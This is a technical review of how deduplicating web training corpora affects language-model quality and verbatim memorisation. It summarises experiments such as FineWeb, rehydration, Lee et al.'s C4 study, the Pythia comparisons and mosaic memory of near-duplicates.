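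MinHash alone removed 84% of the tokens and lowered the average by 0.38 points, which is probably noise. Hugging Face, the company that released FineWeb, ran a similar test with a 1.8-billion-parameter model and found that removing the duplicates between releases neither improved nor harmed it. About 200 billion unique tokens remained, and the model trained on 350 billion, so it still trained on each text 1.75 times on average.

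Tencent's experiment was unlikely to detect harm from repeated documents, because each model trained on less than 5% of the undeduplicated corpus. If Wang and colleagues sampled that text at random, a page with six copies had only about a 3% chance of appearing more than once. The experiment was better able to detect harm from repeated menus and notices, because the most common ones have so many copies that even a small sample contains several.

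The largest gain came from web pages containing code. Wang and colleagues applied their rule to 561.5 billion tokens of such pages and kept 89% of them. The average score on five benchmarks rose from 37.98 to 41.40, and every benchmark improved:

| Benchmark | No deduplication | Tencent's rule |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 36.93 | 39.30 |
| HumanEval+ | 51.53 | 57.06 |
| LiveCodeBench | 12.99 | 14.72 |
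| FullStackBench | 35.29 | 37.37 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 53.18 | 58.53 |

Here the training run was more than half the size of the corpus, so repeated passages had more chance to harm the model. The difference of 3.42 points across five benchmarks is probably real, so removing repeated passages from these pages probably helped. The result does not show that the formula was the reason, because Wang and colleagues did not test the suffix array or the one-copy rule on these pages.

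### How deduplication can discard good text

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, expected that removing near-duplicates across all of Common Crawl would produce better models. They worked from the newest of 96 releases to the oldest, and this deduplication cut about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. They then trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. The model trained on the deduplicated text improved little over one trained on the original, and scored far below one trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus. When they removed near-duplicates only within each release, 20 trillion tokens remained and the model matched the one trained on RefinedWeb. They report using MinHash with 14 bands of 8 values, which flags 92% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8, rather than the 14 bands of 9 in the earlier table.

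To find out why, Penedo and colleagues took one release from late 2013. The search across releases had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and deleted about 460 billion. They removed duplicates within the deleted text, and a model trained on what remained did better than one trained on the text the search had kept. The kept pages contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text. A page survived in the oldest release only if nothing like it appeared in any later one, and pages that disappear after one crawl tend to be poor.

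They also tried adding lighter methods to the search within each release, such as keeping one page per web address or one copy of each repeated line. These methods removed between 71.5% and 85% of the tokens, and all of them produced worse models.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found the same effect in DCLM-baseline, the filtered corpus from DataComp-LM. Quality filters favour pages that have partial copies elsewhere, so the filtered corpus is rich in duplicates. *LLM360 K2* (2025), the report on an earlier model from K2-V2's developers, suggests that this is partly because people repost well-regarded articles. Suppose that a filtered pool holds 100 good pages with five copies each and 200 mediocre pages with one copy each. Deduplication would cut the good pages' share of documents from 71% (500 of 700) to 33% (100 of 300).

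Fang and colleagues separated the benefit of choosing frequently copied pages from the harm of training on every copy. They used several methods to draw samples of 138 billion tokens from the corpus's 3.8 trillion, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each sample.

| How they chose the sample | Average on 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Whole groups of duplicates at random, with every copy | 34.1 | 25.1 |
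| One copy per group, at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Documents at random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| One copy of each document that had at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| One copy of the documents that ranked best on both quality score and number of copies | 46.1 | 46.0 |

Drawing documents at random gave a page with seven copies about a 23% chance of entering the sample, against 3.6% for a page with one copy. The page with seven copies had only about a 2% chance of entering twice. Random sampling therefore favoured pages with many copies without repeating them much, which explains why it beat deduplication. Taking whole groups of copies kept the repetition and gave by far the worst model.

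The gap of nearly 14 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, overstates the harm from deduplication. The questions have four options, so guessing scores 25, and the model trained on deduplicated text scored barely above that. With another team's deduplicated version of the same corpus, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.6 on the 22 tasks, 0.8 points lower than with random sampling. A 12-billion-parameter model lost 1.7 points on the 22 tasks and 1.5 on MMLU.

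### Putting copies back

Developers can remove all duplicates, record how many copies each document had, and then repeat selected documents. The FineWeb team calls this "rehydration". Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) used it in *FineWeb2* for web text in languages other than English. They first reduced each group of near-duplicates in a language to one document, then ran their quality filters and calculated what share of documents the filters removed at each group size.

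For most of the languages Penedo and colleagues examined, the filters' removal rate was roughly U-shaped, higher for pages with no copies or a great many than for those in between. They gave the group size with the lowest removal rate a weight of 10, so each document in groups of that size occurred ten times. They gave a weight of 1 to group sizes with a removal rate above the overall average, and weights in between to the rest.

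For example, suppose the filters remove 40% of all documents, 25% of those in groups of the best size, and 31% of those in groups of another size. If the weight rises linearly from 1 at 40% to 10 at 25%, the second size gets a weight of 1 + 9 × (40 − 31)/(40 − 25) = 6.4.

FineWeb2 tested each step by training models of 1.46 billion parameters in nine languages, each on 350 billion tokens. Deduplication generally helped, but the gains varied widely, and some languages gained little or nothing. Rehydration helped even those languages. The benefit from deduplication does not contradict the earlier FineWeb result, because FineWeb2's comparison text had been neither filtered for quality nor deduplicated within each release, so it still contained the largest groups of spam and boilerplate.

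*K2-V2*, by contrast, gives the highest weights to the documents with the most copies. Penedo and colleagues object that such documents are generally of lower quality, and K2-V2's developers found boilerplate in their largest groups of duplicates, which supports the objection. Fixed weights also transfer badly between languages, because the groups are smaller in a smaller corpus.

Which copy a developer keeps matters more when the developer makes that choice repeatedly. K2-V2's developers prefer copies from curated collections over copies from Common Crawl, and recent versions over older ones.

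Rehydration has been used for other corpora, though its effect has not always been tested. In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of European Portuguese from the national web archive. They gave larger groups higher weights, up to a cap, and stored the weights beside the text so that developers could choose whether to use them. They did not train a model to test whether the weights helped.

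Fang and colleagues tried the more direct approach of setting the number of copies by a document's quality score rather than by how many copies were on the web. When good text was plentiful, one copy of each of the best documents worked best. They then repeated the test by building a training set of 138 billion tokens from a pool of only 280 billion, duplicates included. Using up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of weaker ones scored 41.2 on the 22 tasks. Repeating every document equally scored 40.4, as did using five copies of the best and none of the rest. These differences are small, but all three methods did much better than a sample that kept the original duplicates, which scored 34.1.

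### Agreement between sources

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* tests whether a document's presence in several corpora is a sign of quality. If several teams filtered the web separately and all kept the same page, the page is probably good. The method merges existing corpora in one language, groups near-duplicates with MinHash, and keeps one copy of each document that appears in at least two corpora. It needs almost no extra computation, because deduplication already finds the groups.

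For Arabic, quality filtering and deduplication left 177.8 billion tokens, of which 54.1 billion came from documents with at least two sources. The researchers trained models of 1.46 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens and compared them with a model trained on the best single corpus for each language:

| Language | Best single corpus | Merged and deduplicated | At least two sources |
|---|---|---|---|
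| Arabic | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.161 |
| Hindi | 0.080 | 0.089 | 0.087 |
| Turkish | 0.194 | 0.203 | 0.204 |

Requiring a second source helped in Arabic but made little difference in Hindi or Turkish, where merging the corpora had already produced most of the gain. Agreement between the corpora is also not fully independent, because one of them, CulturaX, includes material from another, the multilingual version of C4. Some of the overlap between these two therefore reflects one team's choice rather than two separate choices.

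Appearing in only one source is not a sign that a document is poor. ArabicWeb24 was the best single Arabic corpus, yet 93.8% of its documents survived deduplication against the others. When the researchers removed the documents that only ArabicWeb24 had, the score of the merged Arabic corpus fell from 0.153 to 0.144. Appearing in several sources is therefore a better reason to favour a document than appearing in only one is to delete it.

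### The harm from repetition

The strongest early evidence for keeping few copies came from Anthropic. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiments, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% were repeated from a small pool of text. When that pool was 0.1% of the training data, repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as a model half its size.

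A few repeats did little damage, and so did thousands of repeats of a tiny pool. The damage was worst in between, where the pool was small enough to memorise but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity. Hernandez and colleagues explain this with rough figures for loss, the average error in predicting the next token. The loss is about 2.0 for the 800-million-parameter model, 2.2 for a model half that size, and 0 for memorised text. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth of its training data and predicts the rest as badly as the smaller one, its average loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0, or 1.98. That is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorisation even though it makes the model worse at predicting new text.

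The repetition particularly damaged the model's ability to copy. The researchers measured this by repeating the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* eleven times and checking how well the model predicted it. When 3% of tokens were repeated at the most harmful frequency, some models copied only as well as models a third of their size, though their general performance fell no more than if they had been 15% smaller.

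The exact figures no longer look reliable. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) objects that Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, which was too few for the large models and far too many for the small ones. The paper gives that number as 300 billion instead of 100 billion, but the objection holds either way. Hernandez's 800-million-parameter model trained on 125 tokens per parameter, while the 7-billion-parameter models of Fang and colleagues trained on about 20.

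Later work repeats whole datasets instead of a small pool. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that each further repetition does more harm than the last, and that the harm rises faster for larger models and for smaller amounts of unique text. The model still learns something from repeated tokens, so repetition lowers its quality only when the harm outweighs that benefit.

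Hernandez and colleagues found that fewer repeats are enough to harm larger models. They projected that repeating text only twice would noticeably harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but they assumed 100 billion training tokens, and real models of that size train on far more. The rehydration tests used small models, so a weight of 10 that helps a 1.46-billion-parameter model could still be too high for a much larger one.

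Fang and colleagues found that stronger weight decay could offset part of the harm from repeating training data. They trained a model of 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens, either in one pass over fresh text or in ten passes over a tenth as much. The average score on the 22 tasks was 55.0 with one pass and 48.9 with ten. Doubling the weight decay, which keeps the model's parameters small and so discourages memorisation, raised the ten-pass score to 52.3. With this change, ten passes over the filtered corpus did better than one pass over the collection it came from, which was ten times larger.

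Training for ten passes also removed most of the advantage of keeping duplicates. After one pass, the model trained with duplicates scored 55.0 on the 22 tasks and the model trained on deduplicated data scored 53.3. After ten, they scored 49.0 and 49.5, although the model trained with duplicates still led on MMLU, 52.9 to 51.4.

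## How much deduplication reduces memorisation

A model that trains on many copies of a text is more likely to repeat it word for word, so developers also deduplicate to limit memorisation. Removing duplicates cut verbatim copying more than tenfold in one experiment but made almost no difference in another. Most of the direct comparisons date from 2021 to 2023 and used models of 12 billion parameters or fewer. They help explain how copying depends on repetition, but their percentages do not carry over to the largest models of 2026.

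### Measures of memorisation

The simplest test is to let a model write without a prompt and look for training text in the output. Researchers usually measure the share of output tokens that belong to a run of 50 or more tokens that also occurs in the training data. This share is the token coverage of the model's output by its training corpus, with n set at 50. It measures how often the model copies without a prompt, but it misses text that the model could have reproduced and didn't.

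Prefix continuation finds more of that text. A researcher gives the model the opening of a passage from the training data and checks whether the model produces the rest. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, define a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain some k-token string p followed directly by s, and the model produces s when given p and made to choose the most likely token at every step. For example, if the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

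Measured memorisation depends on how much of a passage the model is given. In a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated passages, a 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. A model can also complete some passages without having memorised them, such as a sequence of consecutive numbers. To control for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. It completed about 6%, against 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on the passages.

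The two tests find overlapping but different sets of memorised passages. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, generated several hundred billion tokens from the same 6-billion-parameter model. Only about 35% of the passages that the model could continue when given their true openings appeared in this output. The output also contained some training passages that the model had failed to continue.

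A counterfactual test asks how much a model's predictions depend on having trained on one particular text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of a text x as

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. If models trained on a news story predict 80% of its tokens correctly and the others predict 30%, the story scores 0.5. Training a separate pair of models for every text would take too much compute, and random variation between two runs would hide the effect. Zhang and colleagues instead took about 2.1 million documents from a corpus and trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of them. They could then score any document by comparing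 the models trained on it with the rest.

The counterfactual measure gives repeated text a low score. If a page has ten copies, a model that did not train on one of them still has a 1 − 0.75⁹, or 92%, chance of having trained on at least one of the other nine, so leaving out a single copy changes little. Among the roughly 38,000 RealNews articles with near-duplicates, the score tended to fall as the number of copies rose (correlation −0.39). Models reproduce a text more often when they have trained on more copies of it, so a notice that appears on thousands of pages can count as heavily memorised by the first two tests and barely memorised by the counterfactual one.

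### The experiment on C4

Lee and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters, similar in design to GPT-2. One trained on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated strings of 50 or more tokens. Each model made about two epochs, or full passes over its data. The researchers then had each model write 100,000 samples of up to 512 tokens with no prompt, drawing every token at random from the 50 likeliest. These are the shares of output tokens that lay inside a 50-token copy of training text:

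| Training data | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated strings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one epoch, removing near-duplicates reduced copying from the training data about tenfold, and removing repeated strings reduced it fourteenfold. The near-duplicate search deleted only about 3% of the documents, so a small part of the corpus accounted for most of the copying.

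The second epoch narrowed the gap. Copying rose by 40% in the model trained without near-duplicates and by 22% in the one trained without repeated strings, as expected when a model trains on each text again. Lee and colleagues do not explain why it fell in the model trained on the original corpus. They trained each of the large models only once, so chance may explain some of these changes, but it is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

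Lee and colleagues also tested copying by giving each model the first 32 tokens of an example and counting the continuation as a copy if its edit similarity to the true one was above 0.8. When the examples came from training text with duplicates, the model trained on the original C4 copied more than 40% of the time. Both models trained on deduplicated data still copied more often from these examples than from unique ones, and Lee and colleagues suggest that stricter deduplication may be needed to eliminate this tendency. Part of the difference could also come from templates. A model that has learned the layout of the flight advertisements, for example, could score above 0.8 on one that it never trained on.

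Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting new text. The percentages do not measure harm to privacy, because Lee and colleagues counted a copied licence notice the same way as a copied telephone number.

### How copying rises with the number of copies

Copying is concentrated in a small part of C4 because models reproduce duplicated strings disproportionately often. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often 100-character strings from the training data appeared in the output of models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. A string that occurred ten times in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often in the output as a string that occurred once. Sampling from the training data at random would have produced it only ten times as often.

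If the rate grows as a power of the number of copies, these figures imply a power of about three, so halving the number of copies cuts the rate to an eighth. Splitting a corpus into 32 parts and searching each separately leaves an average of 8.7 out of ten copies, as calculated in the previous section, which by this rough rule would lower the rate by only a third. With a hundred copies, the same method leaves about 31 and would lower the rate by 97%.

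The rule probably overstates the effect of repetition itself. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled the rate at every level of duplication. Doubling the copies also doubles the number of times a model trains on the text, but by the rule it would raise the rate eightfold. Part of the difference may arise because heavily copied text, such as menus and notices, is easier to predict than ordinary prose. Carlini and colleagues found a similar effect in Google's T5 models. Passages repeated 138 to 158 times were more likely to be memorised than those repeated 159 to 196 times, and most passages in the first group consisted mainly of blank space.

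Kandpal and colleagues then tested two of the C4 models, one trained on the original corpus and one trained without repeated strings. From a million samples of 256 tokens each, they recovered 1,427,212 different 400-character strings of training text from the first model and 68,090 from the second, about a 21-fold reduction. They chose 400 characters to avoid searching for strings shorter than the 50 tokens that the deduplication targeted. The figure therefore describes the lengths at which deduplication should work best and does not cover shorter copied strings, such as a name with an address.

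Deduplication had less effect on tests that identify which passages in the output are copies. Kandpal and colleagues scored each test by its chance of ranking a copied passage above a new one, where guessing gives 0.5. The score fell from 0.76 to 0.67 for one test and from 0.86 to 0.68 for another. It barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.87, for the third test, which compares the model's predictions with those of another model. The deduplicated model copied much less often, but someone with its output could still pick out many of the copies.

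### Repeated text that the removal missed

Carlini and colleagues tested the three C4 models on passages grouped by how often each occurred in the original corpus. They drew about the same number from each range of repeat counts, because a random sample would have contained almost no heavily repeated passages. The model trained on the original C4 exactly continued 3.6% of passages with fewer than 35 copies, compared with 1.2% for the model trained without repeated strings. Deduplication reduced memorisation of passages with up to about 100 copies but made no difference beyond that. The deduplicated model exactly continued passages with at least 408 copies more often than those in any less repeated group.

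Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the limits of any search over hundreds of gigabytes. If a passage had thousands of copies, some slightly altered, a search could delete most of them and still leave dozens. This result is compatible with the tenfold drop in unprompted copying, even though the most repeated passages should account for most of that copying, because the two tests measure different things. A model trained on fifty surviving copies of a notice may still be able to finish it when given its opening, but it will begin the notice unprompted far less often than a model trained on fifty thousand.

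Larger models also need fewer copies to memorise a passage. Among models trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte mixture of web pages, books, code and other text, the share of passages that a model could continue rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. This sample was also weighted towards repeated text.

Meta's OPT models had a much lower memorisation rate. Even the 66-billion-parameter version could reproduce the continuations of a smaller share of Pile passages than a 125-million-parameter model trained on the Pile itself. Meta had deduplicated OPT's training data, but it had also removed parts of the Pile and added other sources. Carlini and colleagues did not have that training data, so they could not tell whether deduplication or the different mix of sources lowered the rate.

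### Experiments where deduplication changed little

Pythia is a set of models that the research group EleutherAI released in two versions, one trained on the Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) gave the models the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether they produced the next 32 exactly. The 12-billion-parameter model trained on the ordinary Pile did so for 1.62% of sequences. The models trained on the deduplicated copy did so only slightly less often.

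Each Pythia model trained on 146 million sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 299 billion tokens. The deduplicated models trained for 1.5 epochs, so their corpus held about 200 billion tokens. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the extra half epoch may have offset the benefit of deduplication.

Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of four Pythia models and searched the training data for runs of 50 or more tokens in the output:

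| | 1.4 billion parameters, ordinary | 1.4 billion, deduplicated | 6.9 billion, ordinary | 6.9 billion, deduplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output tokens copied | 0.453% | 0.578% | 0.548% | 0.596% |
| Different 50-token strings found | 811,384 | 837,582 | 1,281,172 | 1,313,758 |
| Estimated total of such strings | 4,366,732 | 4,147,688 | 6,762,021 | 6,761,831 |

The last row shows an estimate of how many strings would appear if the model kept generating text, based on how often new ones were still appearing. The estimate was 5% lower for the smaller deduplicated model and practically unchanged for the larger one. The method tends to underestimate the total, so even the 5% difference is weak evidence of a benefit. The deduplicated models also copied at a higher rate than the ordinary ones. Nasr and colleagues don't explain that increase, but they attribute the small fall in the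 total to deduplication that was too coarse.

Zhang and colleagues compared counterfactual scores for the original C4 and for C4 without near-duplicates, and found no significant difference. This result conflicts least with the tenfold reduction, because the counterfactual measure already gives repeated text low scores. Removing that text takes out low-scoring documents and leaves the scores of the rare, highly memorised ones unchanged. Deduplication also removed only about 3% of the corpus. The researchers still easily found near-duplicates among the low-scoring documents, including placeholder pages for former pupils of American high schools that differed only in the pupil's name and school. The edit similarity of these pages was close to the threshold of 0.8.

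### Why the results differ

Model size cannot explain the conflict between the C4 and Pythia results, because the C4 models had 1.5 billion parameters and the smaller Pythia pair had 1.4 billion.

The extra training explains some of it. If doubling the epochs triples the rate of copying, as Kandpal and colleagues found, then training for 1.5 epochs instead of one should multiply it by about 1.9. In the C4 experiment, a second epoch raised copying in the deduplicated models by 40% at most. Nasr and colleagues also recovered more training text from C4 models that had trained for more epochs. But an increase of this size would leave most of a tenfold reduction in place.

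Coarse deduplication is a better explanation, although Lee and colleagues also removed whole documents in one of their two versions of C4, and that alone cut copying tenfold. The results probably differ because of what each corpus contained beforehand. Google had already deleted repeated paragraphs from C4, so much of the remaining repetition was in templated pages, which a search for similar documents can find. The Pile includes a lot of code and other text in which unrelated documents share long passages. According to Carlini and colleagues, the passages that Pile-trained models of every size could reproduce were mostly code snippets and heavily repeated texts such as open-source licences. A search for similar documents keeps two different programs that open with the same licence, so both copies of the licence remain.

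Measured memorisation also depends on how researchers count copies. Lee and colleagues found that more than 5% of the tokens generated by GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model trained on the Pile, lay inside 50-token copies of training text. Nasr and colleagues found only 0.160% for the same model. They began each sample with five tokens from Wikipedia and discarded repetitive matches, such as blank space and lists of numbers. Their measure therefore excludes some of the text that deduplication is best at removing, which may have made its benefit look smaller.

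None of these experiments varied the strictness of deduplication while holding the corpus, the model and the number of epochs fixed, so it is unknown how a threshold of 0.7 would compare with one of 0.8 in preventing memorisation. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao et al., 2025) also lists as unresolved whether duplication has the same effect in code as in prose, and whether it matters when in training the copies appear.

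### Measurements on newer models

A recent test supports the link between copies and memorisation in Olmo 3, whose developers deduplicated its training data thoroughly. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports a test in which the model received the first half of each of 1,000 hundred-token passages from its training data and generated ten continuations per passage. It reproduced the second half exactly in 0.2% of attempts for passages that occurred once in the training data, 0.9% for those that occurred two to nine times, and 2.8% for those that occurred ten times or more.

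These percentages come from very few copies. Only 86 of the passages occurred once, so 0.2% of their 860 attempts is about two continuations. The 2.8% is about 59 continuations, but these were not independent. In a related measurement, when the model copied from a prompt at all, it did so in about seven of the ten attempts, so the 59 may come from fewer than ten passages. The trend is in the same direction as in the older work, but its size is very uncertain.

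The other 914 passages occurred at least twice, although the Allen Institute had removed exact duplicates, near-duplicate documents and long repeated strings. The institute's last search considered only repeated strings of at least 500 bytes. A hundred tokens of English usually take up 400 to 500 characters, so the search would usually miss a copied passage of that length if the text around it differed. The passages may not be a random sample, so the proportion may be different in the whole corpus.

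Changing the training procedure may limit memorisation more than deduplication does. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, describes inserting passages from Project Gutenberg books into the training data up to 128 times each. It reports no sign of memorisation at any number of copies, even when the prompt contained 5,000 tokens of the book. The developers had trained the models with "goldfish loss", which excludes some tokens when calculating the model's errors. The model never learns to predict those tokens from that passage, so it tends to diverge from the text when reproducing it. The procedure must exclude the same tokens each time a passage appears, or the model would learn them from the other copies.

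The experiment had no matching models trained with ordinary loss, so it does not show how much the models would otherwise have memorised the inserted books. The older results suggest that 128 copies would usually leave a clear trace in a model of 70 billion parameters.

### Predicting which texts a model will memorise

Some text remains memorised after deduplication. A developer might want to find it before training a large model, but a small trial model predicts it poorly. Biderman and colleagues found that the 70-million-parameter Pythia model had memorised only 20% of the sequences that the 12-billion-parameter model memorised, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model 80%. The figures for the deduplicated models were similar, at 22% and 81%. Stopping the large model early worked little better. After about a sixth of its training, the deduplicated 12-billion-parameter model had memorised 52%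 of the early sequences that it would memorise by the end.

Predicting memorisation works better for fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller and often private dataset. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, 2026) fine-tuned models on a million sequences of 128 tokens. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, could reproduce the next 50 exactly. They then trained a classifier to predict the memorised sequences from measurements of the original model, such as the probability it gave each sequence and how much its error on the sequence fell after one training step on that sequence alone.

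They removed duplicates and near-duplicates from the classifier's examples so that it could not succeed just by recognising repeated sequences. But the fine-tuned models had still trained on the copies, so the experiment did not test memorisation in deduplicated data. For a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the chance that the classifier ranked a memorised sequence above one that was not memorised was between 0.90 and 0.999, depending on the dataset.

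After the classifier's duplicates were removed, memorised sequences still generally contained more repeated text than others the model had found equally easy to learn. Borkar and colleagues counted how often the sequences' 8-grams occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. In one group of mathematical web pages, the median count was about 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for the rest. Emails were an exception for this model, which the researchers think is because many share headers and disclaimers, but the pattern held for emails when they counted 32-grams. A search that compares whole sequences would miss most of this repetition.

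The researchers then deleted the tenth of each dataset that the classifier ranked as riskiest and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model again. Deleting a random tenth served as a control:

| Fine-tuning data | Memorised, all data | Memorised, random tenth deleted | Memorised, riskiest tenth deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3.72% | 3.65% | 1.87% |
| Conversations with chatbots | 4.87% | 4.54% | 2.90% |
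| Mathematical web pages | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| Older books | 0.072% | 0.067% | 0% |
| General web pages | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0% |

The deletions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, by at most 1.6% on new text of the same kind, and changed its score on each of five benchmarks by at most 1.7 points. The method is least effective on code and conversations, where memorisation is most common. It also becomes less effective as models grow. Across Qwen models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size raised the memorised share by 2.5 to 7 times, depending on the data, and the classifier was less accurate for the two largest models.

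## How near-duplicates that survive still cause memorisation

Every search for near-duplicates has a threshold, so copies just below it stay in the corpus, and so do passages repeated inside documents that otherwise differ. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found that a copy with a tenth of its tokens changed adds about 60% as much to memorisation as an exact copy. They call this mosaic memory because they believe a model pieces a text together from overlapping versions of it.

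### How the study measured an altered copy

The researchers used Meta's Llama 2 7B to write 200 artificial sequences of exactly 100 tokens each, and chose half of them at random. They inserted each chosen sequence ten times into one of 100 public-domain books, once unchanged and nine times in altered form, and left out the other 100 sequences. They then trained existing models for one more pass over the books (continued pretraining), which held 8.8 million tokens in all. The four main models were GPT-Neo 1.3B, Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

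To detect memorisation, the researchers compared how well the trained model and Llama 2 predicted each sequence. A sequence that the trained model predicts unusually well by comparison was probably in its training data. The test's score is its chance of ranking a sequence from the books above one that was not in the training data, so guessing gives 0.5. For GPT-Neo, the score was 0.61 after one exact copy, 0.96 after ten exact copies, and 0.92 after one exact copy and nine copies that each had ten tokens replaced.

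The score does not rise in equal steps with each copy, so 0.92 alone doesn't reveal how much an altered copy is worth. The researchers therefore repeated the training with one exact copy, two, and so on up to ten, and looked up how many exact copies would have produced the same score. If that number is ν, the exact duplicate equivalent of one altered copy is

ρ = (ν − 1) / (10 − 1)

The formula subtracts 1 from both numbers because one exact copy was always present. In one run with ten tokens replaced, the score matched that of 6.36 exact copies, so ρ = 5.36/9, or about 0.60. An altered copy with a ρ of 1 adds as much as an exact copy, and one with a ρ of 0 adds nothing.

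### Replaced, inserted and shuffled tokens

With ten of the 100 tokens replaced, ρ ranged from 0.60 for Gemma to 0.65 for GPT-Neo, so two such copies add more to memorisation than one exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, ρ was still between 0.13 and 0.19.

Shilov and colleagues tested the other alterations only on GPT-Neo. With one random token inserted between consecutive 20-grams, ρ was 0.83, and with ten it was 0.70. When they scattered the same 20-grams separately through the books, ρ was 0.48. Learning the fragments individually therefore accounts for more than half of the 0.83, and the rest depends on the fragments being close together. Even when a random token followed every token of the original, ρ was 0.21.

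Changing the order of tokens reduced ρ more, to about 0.53 when the relative order of 10% of token pairs was reversed. When the researchers shuffled 10-grams until half of all pairs were reversed, ρ was 0.44, compared with 0.31 for 10-grams scattered through the books. The model still learned something from having the fragments together, even in the wrong order.

### Shared wording matters more than shared meaning

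In the main experiment, another model proposed the replacement tokens, so they were plausible in context. When Shilov and colleagues used random tokens instead, ρ for ten replacements fell from 0.65 to 0.54. Replacing fifteen tokens with plausible ones lowered it slightly more, to 0.52.

They also asked three models to paraphrase the sequences. This table compares the paraphrases with copies that have random replacements, by how many of a sequence's 97 runs of four tokens survived:

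| Altered copies | Four-token runs shared, on average | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by Llama 3 8B | 7.7 | 0.13 |
| Paraphrases by Mistral 7B | 15.5 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 29.4 | 0.34 |
| 25 tokens replaced at random | 32.8 | 0.29 |
| 20 tokens replaced at random | 41.8 | 0.34 |

Among the paraphrases, ρ rises with the amount of shared wording, although all three keep the meaning. GPT-4o's paraphrases had a slightly higher ρ than random replacements that preserved more four-token runs, so meaning may contribute a little. But a copy with 15 random replacements, which often make the text nonsensical, had a ρ of 0.43, higher than any of the paraphrases.

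### Altered copies in a deduplicated corpus

The researchers searched SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens, to find out how common such copies are. Its makers had removed documents with a 13-gram Jaccard similarity above 0.8, which cut 49.6% of the bytes. Using a suffix array, the researchers found that more than 700,000 different 100-token sequences still occurred at least 1,000 times each. These sequences account for at least 0.1% of the positions in the corpus. That share is small, but models reproduce heavily repeated text most.

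They picked 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each, leaving out those that mostly repeated a few tokens. They then moved a 100-token window through 5% of the corpus, counted the windows within an edit distance of 50 tokens from each sequence, and scaled the counts up to the full corpus. On average, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had about 3,000 more copies within 10 edits and over 20,000 within 50. Some of these near-duplicates came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few facts. Others were software licences with small differences in formatting, or nearly identical excerpts from books.

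These counts describe heavily repeated sequences, and the researchers did not expect a randomly chosen sequence to have many altered copies. But for the repeated ones, altered copies probably contribute more than exact ones. If each of the roughly 4,000 copies within 14 edits has at least 0.6 times the effect of an exact copy, as the artificial sequences suggest, together they have the effect of at least 2,400 exact copies, more than the 1,000 that exist. This estimate is rough, because the researchers measured ρ with nine altered copies and the effects of thousands may not add up.

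Removing exact repeats of 50 tokens, as Lee and colleagues did, would leave many of these copies. Shilov and colleagues estimate that about 2,500 copies within 20 edits of each sequence would remain, and 6,000 within 30. They counted a copy as removed only if it shared a 50-token run with the chosen sequence. A search of the whole corpus would also remove altered copies that share such a run with each other, so fewer copies would probably remain.

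### What token coverage detects

Token coverage roughly measures what drives memorisation if the minimum run is short. The table compares token coverage with ρ for GPT-Neo. The three similarity columns are calculated averages for a 100-token text with changes at random positions.

| Tokens replaced | ρ | Token coverage, 5-grams | Token coverage, 13-grams | Jaccard similarity, 5-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
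| 5 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
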